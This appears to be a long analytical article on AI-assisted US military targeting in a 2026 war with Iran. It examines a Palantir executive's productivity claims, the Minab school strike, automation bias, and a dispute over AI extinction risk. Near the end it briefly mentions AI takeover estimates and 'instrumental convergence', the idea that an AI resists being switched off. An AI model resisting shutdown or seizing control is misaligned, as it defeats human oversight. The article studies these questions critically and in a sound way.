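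Fifty people working 40-hour weeks for two weeks would spend 4,000 hours planning 1,000 strikes, or four hours per strike. One person planning the same number in four hours with AI would spend 14.4 seconds on each. The labour per strike falls a thousandfold, because the staff shrinks by a factor of 50 and each person's hours by a factor of 20. Wartime headquarters work longer hours, and if the 50 planners worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days, the old method took 8.4 hours per strike and the cut is 2,100-fold. The argument about whether anyone still checks the targets depends on the 14.4 seconds, which is the same in both cases.

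### What one person could do in four hours

Nobody can work out in 14 seconds what a building is used for, who is inside and whether the law permits an attack on it. Given how US Central Command prepares its strikes, other people have probably done that work before the planner in Sankar's example begins, though the planner may be skipping it.

The command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, along with "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to targets, for example a bunker-buster to a buried facility. The strategy staff combine the results into a war plan, which the operations staff break down into daily orders for aircraft, usually two days ahead.

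A planner who starts with 1,000 researched targets from such a database could plausibly assign them to the available aircraft and missiles in four hours. If the software drafts the whole schedule and flags 40 conflicts, such as two flights that need the same tanker at the same time, the planner has six minutes for each conflict. The planner would not review the other 960 strikes individually at this stage, which is acceptable only if somebody checked them earlier and the information is still correct.

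The comparison is unfair, however, if the 50 people also did the research and the one person did not. If three of the old four hours per strike were spent on research and one on scheduling, the fair comparison is between one hour and 14.4 seconds, a 250-fold cut that would still be remarkable. In his published remarks, Sankar does not specify which tasks he counted, or whether he included the time of military lawyers, the officers who approve the strikes and the aircrews who plan their own flights.

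### The stages of targeting

Joint Publication 3-60, the US military's targeting manual, divides planned targeting into six phases. The table adds where software such as Maven can help and who has to decide.

| Phase | Work | Where software helps | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Set the purpose of the strikes and the limits on them | Summarising intelligence | The commander |
| 2. Target development | Research each candidate, check it against the no-strike lists and nominate it | Detecting objects, collecting records, ranking candidates | Analysts confirm the intelligence; the commander or a delegate, advised by lawyers, confirms that the target is valid |
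| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians | Proposing and comparing weapons | The weaponeer recommends; high expected harm requires a more senior officer's approval |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Approve the list and give each target to a unit | Drafting the schedule | The commander or a delegate |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Plan the mission, confirm the target and strike | Planning routes, updating positions | The unit's commander and the crew, who can call off the attack |
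| 6. Assessment | Judge the damage | Comparing images, drafting reports | The commander, who can order another strike |

Sankar's four hours fit best in the third and fourth phases. Most of the work of establishing what a target is and whether it is lawful happens in the second phase. For a target that may soon move, such as a missile launcher on a truck, staff use a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and may have to complete it in minutes.

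Some targets need a further approval because an attack could kill many civilians or cause a political crisis. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports as an achievement that the 18th Airborne Corps showed in an exercise that it could complete this "sensitive target" review within two hours. This single step could take up half of Sankar's four hours, though his figure would not include that time if other people carry out the review.

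Whether AI "picks" targets depends on how much of the second phase counts as picking. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask Maven and Claude for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Sankar is right that people approve the targets. His colleague Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK and Europe, made the same point to the BBC, as quoted in International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*: "This is not our role to decide life or death." But if the software ranks 3,000 candidates and the staff only have time for the top 1,000, the ranking has in practice ruled out the other 2,000.

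### Evidence from exercises

The best-known independent figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history. If both groups produced the same output in the same time, that is a hundredfold cut in labour, a tenth of what Sankar claimed.

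The comparison is between a war and an exercise in which the corps fired at practice targets, with no civilians nearby and no enemy trying to deceive it. The corps had also spent years adapting the software to its own methods, so a headquarters that receives the finished product may gain less. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the programme and watched one development exercise in June 2023, but she did not publish the measure on which the two cells performed equally.

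Army leaders also wanted a unit to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike one. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, five times as long as Sankar's planner has. That rate was a goal, and the Field Artillery Association describes the June 2023 exercise named after it as a test of whether the corps' data was ready. The exercises now take place three times a year. The Department of War says that in one recent round, a rocket-launcher crew received targeting data through Maven while loading onto a transport aircraft, but its account gives no timings.

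According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated for Manson's book on Project Maven that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. Sankar describes a drop from two weeks to four hours, which is 84 times faster, so the two estimates roughly agree. His claim is unusual because he says one person can do the work at that speed.

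### Evidence from the war with Iran

US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. Sankar claimed a smaller increase in March. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, he is quoted as saying that the United States had carried out 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, "more than twice" the daily rate of earlier conflicts on that scale, after planning that took "a fraction of the time".

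| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar, October 2026 | Labour per planned strike | 1,000-fold |
| Probasco | Staff needed for the same performance | About 100-fold |
| Official quoted by CSIS | Speed of targeting | 50-fold, if the gains multiply |
| CSIS | Targets struck in a day | 10-fold |
| Sankar, March 2026 | Strikes per day | More than 2-fold |

The improvement is smaller for actual attacks than for planning, as one would expect, because attacks also require aircraft, crews and missiles, which software does not supply. The number of strikes is therefore a poor test of Sankar's claim. The opening day is an especially poor measure of how fast anyone can plan from scratch, because a country that starts a war chooses the date and can prepare its first targets for months. International Business Times reports that Maven helped recommend "hundreds"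 of targets in the first 24 hours. If that is right, many of the 1,000 probably came from lists drawn up earlier.

Later days would be a better test of how much AI speeds planning, since the staff then had to find new targets and respond to damage reports. If Sankar's figure of 2,000 strikes in the first two days is right, the pace then fell to an average of about 306 targets a day, with the remaining 11,000 spread over 36 days. A headquarters seldom had to plan a 1,000-strike day like the one in his example, and the Pentagon has not published how long it took to plan an ordinary day.

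Classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, and at the peak the language models processed about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. CSIS infers that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, which would mean 250,000 tokens each that day, about as many as one very heavy civilian user uses. Few officers could have typed or read that much during a war, so automated tools probably processed most of it. Staff clearly found the models useful enough to rely on, but the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this use had produced.

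### Whether speed leaves more time for judgement

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign at Central Command, said that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", RTÉ reported. Defenders of Maven argue that most of the time it saves was being wasted. CSIS writes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still confirm the labels that the algorithms produce. Some of the work was always too large for people to do carefully. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Before computer vision, most such images went unexamined, so analysts could not use them to learn, for example, that a family had moved into a former barracks.

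Drew Cukor's estimate that his people once had only 3 percent of their time for analysis supports this argument, but only partly. Applied to the old four hours per strike, 3 percent is 7.2 minutes of thought. If software did all the gathering but the thinking took as long as before, 1,000 strikes would still need 120 hours of thought, which is 30 people working for four hours, not the one person Sankar describes. Cukor was speaking loosely, and about intelligence work rather than strike planning, so the exact number means little. Still, removing paperwork explains a fall from 50 people for two weeks to 30 people for an afternoon. To get down to one person, the thinking must also take less time or happen somewhere else.

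At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, said approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply rely on the machine's output. The strike on the school in Minab made such warnings more urgent. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from RUSI, another London think tank, warns that staff may gradually stop noticing how much careful thought they have given up for speed as AI tools spread through ordinary office systems as well as combat ones.

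Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* goes further, asserting that human oversight is "steadily disappearing". It illustrates this with an invented war in which algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month, all of which become potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The example shows how an unusual detail in an image can make a site a potential target, but because it is fictional, it cannot show how often real officers fail to investigate such sites.

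Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, accepts that speed brings risk. He told a conference that people and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wanted "the best human-machine team possible", in which software handles the data and a person supplies context and legal judgement. This design is sensible if the person has time to disagree. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that armed forces delegate more authority to strike quickly and in large numbers, while keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards. Delegation can serve both aims. If thirty officers share 1,000 targets over four hours, they have 7.2 minutes per target, as Cukor's estimate implies, and the plan is ready as soon as it would be with one officer.

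### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice. When it missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only gauges. When it gave wrong advice, most students followed it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

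Students have little training and nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officers. But Mosier and Skitka found similar errors among professional airline pilots in a simulator. Checking is also harder for officers. The students could have caught every mistake by looking at the gauges on another part of the screen, whereas an officer who doubts a target in Maven may need a new satellite image or a call to another agency, which would take longer than 14 seconds.

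A more recent experiment was closer to military work. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who worried about the switch from Claude, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training helps, but that a short introduction could increase misplaced trust. Maven's user base was doubling every six months, so it must have had many users who knew only a little about AI, the group Horowitz and Kahn found most prone to trusting it too much.

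Neither experiment measured officers approving real strikes. The Pentagon could test how well officers check targets by planting known errors in an exercise, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test screeners. If a planner with 1,000 targets and four hours caught 18 of 20 planted errors, Sankar would have a strong answer to his critics. If the planner caught three, the approval would be close to the formality that Amaral described.

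### The Pentagon's rule on human judgement

Probasco's list of Pentagon policies on the responsible use of AI begins with Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time per target or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

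The directive covers weapons, such as a drone that finds and attacks a target by itself, whereas Maven is planning software. An officer who accepts 1,000 of its suggestions in four hours has still formally chosen each target, so the directive's special reviews do not apply, however little the officer checked. The law of war still requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what is feasible depends partly on time and staff. On that reading, Maven raises the standard of care, because a commander whose software saves thousands of hours has a weaker excuse for not checking.

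Two decisions in 2026 pushed the other way. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, and called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the "cornerstone" of how the Pentagon connects its forces, according to CSIS. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" affected human judgement more directly. Anthropic's contract ruled out attacks in which no person took part, a stricter limit than "appropriate levels" of human judgement. If a supplier's contract has no such limit, the remaining limits are the law of war and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

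## The strike on the school in Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. A Tomahawk missile struck the school at about 11:22 a.m., and a second one followed. Saturday is a working day in Iran. The staff had begun closing the school at around 11 after hearing that Tehran was under attack, but many parents were still on their way to collect their children. A Red Crescent medic said the principal moved surviving pupils into a prayer room, where the second missile killed most of them. One girl's father said the second missile hit before he could reach the school, though another timeline puts it at about 2:30 p.m.

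The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the compound's wall. By October 2016, a new wall separated it from the base, and it had three entrances of its own. A football pitch was visible by August 2017. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, thought that even the base was "likely administrative in nature". Minab's mayor said the military had moved out about 15 years earlier, but the Guard's commander-in-chief opened a clinic there in January 2025.

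Counts of the dead have fallen since March, when The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175. Iran's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the United Nations' figure as 157. Searchers never found the remains of three more children, which probably explains why Torpey counts at least 123 children while Iran lists 120. The early totals may have been too high because the bodies were hard to identify. In July, DNA tests matched 62 fragments to 32 pupils.

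### How responsibility became clear

President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", but the evidence already pointed to the United States. News organisations had matched videos of the wreckage to older pictures of the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Reuters (2026) had reported on 5 March that two people involved in the US military's inquiry thought US forces were probably responsible.

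On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the inquiry had reached the same view in its preliminary findings, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. One of the two officials who spoke to The Intercept called it a "targeting error". Central Command had mistaken the school for part of the naval base, using old coordinates from another defence agency, which other reports identified as the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to an intelligence error in the target list. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, none of whom were named.

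These accounts agree closely, but most of them describe the same unfinished inquiry, so their agreement is good evidence of what the investigators thought in March but weaker evidence that they were right. Satellite images independently support the finding that the record was outdated, because they show that the building was once part of the base and later stopped being part of it.

On 13 March, Defense Secretary Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. It is an administrative inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, and the Pentagon can base disciplinary action on its findings. Some members of Congress condemned the military's use of AI against Iran, and others feared that the Pentagon would classify the findings. The Pentagon had not published them by late October, so the public knows about them only through leaks.

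### The warnings

Reports over the summer shifted attention from the old record to the people who might have corrected it. According to Zvezda's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian military broadcaster's summary of a Bloomberg story, a Pentagon analyst had used a digital intelligence tool to note changes at the site. The tool had no link to the official database, so the note did not reach the record that planners used. Zvezda has reason to welcome an American failure and should not be the only source for this account, though it is common for an update in one system not to reach another.

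In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says some of the intelligence used to identify targets in Iran was years out of date. If CNN's sources are right, the command knew in general that its records were old, but this does not show that the officers who approved this target saw a warning about this building. Whether they did would affect both the discipline they face and the legal case against them.

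Forensic Architecture and Sky News published a joint investigation the same month. Iranian outlets had begun reporting an attack on a girls' school at 1:47 p.m., and Forensic Architecture argued that US forces could have reassessed the site before striking again. If the second missile came at 2:30, they had 43 minutes. That is not long for a headquarters on the first day of a war to notice a foreign news report, connect it to one of a thousand targets and stop a missile that may already have been in the air. The argument is stronger for any strikes later that day.

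### Bloomberg's September report and the UN mission

On 18 September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a "cascade of preventable failures". Torpey reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, about a week before Trump blamed Iran. The officials said that information about the site had gaps, that the administration had cut staff who work on protecting civilians, and that Trump's demand for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February had left less time to compile targets. They also blamed too much reliance on Palantir's technology, which Stan specifies was a description of some of Central Command's staff.

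EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. "Recommended" could mean, for example, that Maven found the building in satellite images and proposed it as a new target, or that it ranked an entry on an existing list high enough for the staff to act on.

The second is more likely. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list that the United States built over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers check. They said AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, and a building that had stood in the same place since the 1980s was neither. But Semafor's headline clears AI too completely, because software that ranks an old list can still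 lead people to a bad entry on it.

A UN fact-finding mission submitted its own report on the day Bloomberg published. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The mission said the school was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not gone astray. It accused the United States of recklessness, not of setting out to kill children. Recklessness here means that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. The warnings CNN described would be important evidence of this if the people who approved the strike had seen them.

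### Which causes have evidence

| Possible cause | Public evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-date record of the building | Preliminary military findings; satellite images | Strongly |
| Failure to recheck the record | CNN's three sources; the analyst's unlinked note | Fairly well, though the sources are anonymous |
| Too little time for review | Officials' account of Trump's late demand | Plausible, but without figures |
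| Too much reliance on Maven | Officials involved in the Pentagon's review | Fairly well, but with few details |
| An error by a language model | None specific to this strike | Conjecture |

Several of these could be true together, and the first makes the others more dangerous. If Central Command's records still listed the building as part of a naval base, staff had reason to put it on the target list and none to put it on the no-strike list. A program comparing the two lists would have found no conflict. An officer who saw that result could easily have believed that the software had checked for schools, when it had only checked for schools that someone had already entered.

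The former military leaders told Semafor that people would also have reviewed the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would have removed this one if anyone had identified it as a school. A recent satellite photograph would have shown the football pitch. The reviewers either did not look at one or were checking it for something else, such as whether the aim point was on the roof. Brian Hudson points out in Foreign Policy in Focus that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. A language model on a classified network could not have found the site, because those networks are closed to the internet, but an analyst with a reason to search could have found it in minutes on an ordinary computer.

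Haste can explain why nobody searched that week, but not why the record had been wrong since 2016. The new wall was up about six months before Project Maven began and eight years before Palantir connected Claude to the software, so the basic mistake is older than any of the AI involved.

Maven could also have mattered by increasing the number of targets. CSIS put the first day's total at ten times what was possible before the software existed. If planners had been limited to 100 targets, they might never have reached a minor base in Minab that did mostly office work. This is speculation, since nobody outside the Pentagon knows where the compound ranked, but it shows how software can contribute to a disaster while working as intended. The Pentagon could test the idea by checking whether the compound was among the top 100 targets.

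### Whether Claude was involved

The strike came the day after Trump's order to stop using Claude, while US forces were still using the model in the Iran campaign. Hudson writes that Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets in that campaign, but he concedes that this does not establish that AI chose every target. Klare thought it unclear whether AI had played any part in the Minab strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September have since given good reason to think that Maven played a part, but no published finding ties Claude to the strike.

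Claude could have been involved in a simple way. An officer might have asked for the most important naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz, and Claude might have listed the Minab compound because the record described it as a naval site. Claude would then have accurately summarized a false record. It would be worse if the record warned that it was old and Claude left the warning out. Investigators could find out by reading the logs of what the platform sent to Claude and what Claude returned.

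The distinction matters for Sankar's claim that the Pentagon has replaced Claude without any effect on operations. If a bad summary contributed to the strike, a different model might have done better or worse. If the record itself was wrong, ChatGPT or Grok would have produced the same suggestion from the same entry, and replacing Claude has done nothing to prevent a similar strike.

### Brennan's question to Sankar

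Stan reports that Brennan asked Sankar about the strike in the part of the interview about targeting. CBS News published a transcript that includes the full exchange. Sankar argued in the interview that people carry out targeting and AI does not pick the targets.

Sankar's statement is a persuasive reply to the fear that a machine chose a school and fired at it. Nothing in the leaks suggests that Maven acted alone, and the retired general David Petraeus, who once ran Central Command, said on 23 October that he too believed a person had made the final decision. But the officials in Bloomberg's report made a different criticism, that people had relied too much on the software. That could only happen if people were making the decisions, so Sankar's statement and the officials' criticism can both be true.

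His position leaves open what the staff saw when they opened the record for the compound. Maven may have shown them how old the information was, or it may have displayed a 2013 record in the same format as one from the previous week. It is also unclear whether Maven passed on any warnings held in another system. Palantir's engineers could probably answer these questions, although the answers may be classified.

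Sankar had also given AI credit for the campaign. In March he told Bloomberg TV that people would remember it as the "first large-scale combat operation" that technology had driven and made "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). It is consistent to say that AI made the campaign faster and that people chose the targets, but it is harder to justify claiming credit for the pace while blaming mistakes made at that pace entirely on others.

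### Who is responsible

Palantir's answer is that its customers decide, as its executive Louis Mosley told the BBC. This is correct as a description of military authority, since a commander can reject any Maven proposal and Palantir's engineers cannot order a strike. Petraeus's view supports the company on this point.

The Pentagon has avoided answering questions about the strike, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) noted in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. Hegseth said early on that the United States would "never target civilian targets". Trump first blamed Iran, then said that "mistakes are made" and "nobody did that on purpose".

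That may well be true, but it does not answer the legal complaint. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever the attacker's intentions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Later reports of an analyst's note and repeated warnings have strengthened that case. If accurate, they mean that people inside the military knew something was wrong and that checking again was feasible, which weakens any defense that nobody could have known about the school.

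An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also puts the responsibility on the Pentagon. It argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. But the Army's inspector general found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two laws on preventing civilian casualties. If the inspector general is right, commitment will not be enough until the Pentagon rebuilds what the administration cut. The article is more convincing on the software, arguing that bad data has always led to bad strikes and that AI lets the military act on it faster and more often.

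The Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command share responsibility for the data itself. The agency reportedly supplied the coordinates, while the command maintained the list and chose to use them. Each could say that checking was the other's job, which may be how an entry stayed wrong for nearly ten years. The command has the weaker excuse, because it can recheck a building before firing at it, while the agency cannot keep every one of its many thousands of building records current.

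Palantir's share of the blame depends on facts that have not come out. If Maven displayed a clear warning that the record was old and an officer dismissed it, the fault would lie almost wholly with the command. If the intelligence database never sent Maven the warning, the blame would fall mainly on whoever was supposed to connect the two systems, which could be the Pentagon or its contractor. But if Maven received the warning and showed it only after three clicks, or ranked the target highly without taking the record's age into account, then Palantir designed a tool that made the mistake more likely. It would be a poor defence for Palantir to say that a person made the decision, because its product had shaped what that person knew. Hudson makes the general point that AI can influence a strike by determining which facts an officer never sees.

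Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. The added AI could help. A program could compare each record with a recent satellite image and flag any building that has gained a wall or a playground. It could check every target on the list, including those analysts have no time to review, and it would very likely have flagged the school in Minab. But officials reportedly bypassed warnings before that strike, so another warning will help only if the software holds the target back until someone has looked at the new image, and if commanders accept that some strikes will be delayed.

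## Sankar's attack on effective altruism

On CBS, Sankar also tried to explain why so many of the people who build AI are afraid of it. He blamed effective altruism. As Stan and Quiroz-Gutierrez report his remarks, the argument runs as follows:

1. The United States has about 2,000 AI researchers.
2. The "vast majority" of them share the worldview of effective altruism.
3. Effective altruism is a "millenarian doomsday cult", whose members have been imagining AI catastrophes since the early 2000s.
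4. Their warnings are therefore theological and not scientific.

A millenarian movement expects the present world to end soon and something radically different to replace it. Sankar thinks many people in Silicon Valley have a "God-shaped hole" in their hearts and have filled it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason at least as well as a person. He had already made this argument to Ross Douthat of the New York Times, according to Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion*. On CBS he gave the example of a young researcher named Jacob Coxon.

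### Coxon and the 10 percent

Coxon is 27 and won a silver medal for the UK at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. He joined OpenAI's technical staff in July 2023 and moved to Anthropic in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

On 8 September he resigned in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that surpasses people and improves itself. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that the announcement had more than 110 million views within about a day. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure they are under,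 but not fake, and said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Sankar said Coxon put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 percent, and Stan also attributes that number to Coxon. Sankar may have been thinking of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend). Hubinger responded to the resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade".

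Coxon sounded more pessimistic six days before the CBS interview. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, quotes his testimony to the New York City Council that loss of control was more likely than not on the current path and "could end in human extinction". The two estimates are compatible. If the chance of losing control is just over 50 percent, a 10 percent chance of extinction means that roughly one in five losses of control would lead to extinction.

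### Who counts as an AI researcher

Sankar's figure of 2,000 is too low for people who publish AI research. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 percent, so the group must have contacted roughly 18,500 people worldwide. If only one in nine worked in the United States, that would be about 2,000 people, and the true share was almost certainly higher. The survey also leaves out the many company researchers who publish nothing, and the field has grown since.

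The number is more plausible for the people who design and train frontier models at a handful of American companies, although those companies do not publish a count. The number is too high for AI safety specialists. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time in that field worldwide, including in policy and other non-technical jobs.

The definition of "AI researcher" affects the rest of the argument. Effective altruists are probably most common among safety specialists and least common among the many thousands of people who publish on subjects such as image recognition. Narrowing the group would make Sankar's "most" more believable, but he would then be describing a specialism rather than America's AI researchers as a whole.

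### How many of them are effective altruists

Sankar gave no evidence for "the vast majority", and AI Impacts did not ask its respondents whether they belonged to the movement. A smaller survey is more relevant. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal.

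*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes this as one of two ideas on which the movement's case about AI usually rests. The other is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very intelligent machine could pursue something terrible. People who had absorbed the movement's outlook on AI would very likely know both terms. Yet 78 percent of the experts in Field's sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of those who agreed must not have known one of the movement's basic terms.

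Field's sample was small and may not represent the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, which have closer ties to effective altruism. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that many effective altruists have gone to work at those companies, often on safety. This was partly deliberate, as 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has for years advised talented people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Sankar might be right about some teams, but nobody has published figures showing this.

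### What researchers think the risk is

The median respondent to the 2023 survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent. The median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5 percent, as it had been in AI Impacts' earlier surveys of 738 people in 2022 and 352 in 2016. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent. The estimate Sankar treated as a mark of cult belief was therefore above the median but common among published researchers. About two-thirds of the 2023 respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

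Well-known individuals tend to give higher numbers. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told the New York council that the chance of an AI takeover was "roughly one in three". Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at the same hearing could not put a number on the worst case.

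| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, October 2026 | Humanity loses control of AI | More than 50% | Not stated |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI takeover | About 33% | Not stated |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 10–20% | 30 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | 10 years |
| Median researcher, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% | Not stated |

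These people were estimating different things, and none of them calculated the answer from data. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about future superintelligence, and he rates the danger from current models as low, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). In the 2023 survey, the median rose to 10 percent when AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI. A catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, so some respondents must have been reacting to the wording. Sankar has a fair point, because "10 percent" should not be treated as a measurement.

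The surveys have other weaknesses. About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts has also received money from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. AI changes quickly, so opinion may have shifted considerably in either direction in the three years since 2023.

### Whether the movement is a doomsday cult

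"Doomsday cult" is a strange name for effective altruists, who also work on global health and pandemic preparedness, and some of whom give a tenth of their salary to prevent malaria. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, discussed global health and pandemic preparedness with Harris (2026) in *EA, AI, and the End of Work*.

It fits the movement's "longtermist" wing somewhat better. Longtermists argue that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so preventing a disaster that would end the human future matters more than almost anything else a person could do today. Many of them think AI is the most likely cause of such a disaster. A small group that believes the end may be near, and that its own work could avert it, obviously resembles a religious movement. Some of its forecasts have already failed. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions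 of People. This Is Not Okay*, a sceptical reply to Coxon and Hubinger, describes a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

But the longtermist case consists of premises that an outsider can examine and reject, as Goertzel does. The movement's critics also disagree about what it believes. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group effective altruism with six related outlooks, which Torres together calls a "secular religion". A guest on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* similarly described Silicon Valley's talk about AI as "quasi-religious". However, Torres and Gebru say that this faith is driving the race to build AGI, whereas Sankar says that it hinders AI's benefits. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied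 to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses the movement of being too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines.

Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, answered the "God-shaped hole" charge five months before Sankar repeated it on television. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026), she admits that people at Bay Area parties joke about "building God", but says that nobody she has met means it literally. She is not neutral, but she has met many more of these people than most of their critics have.

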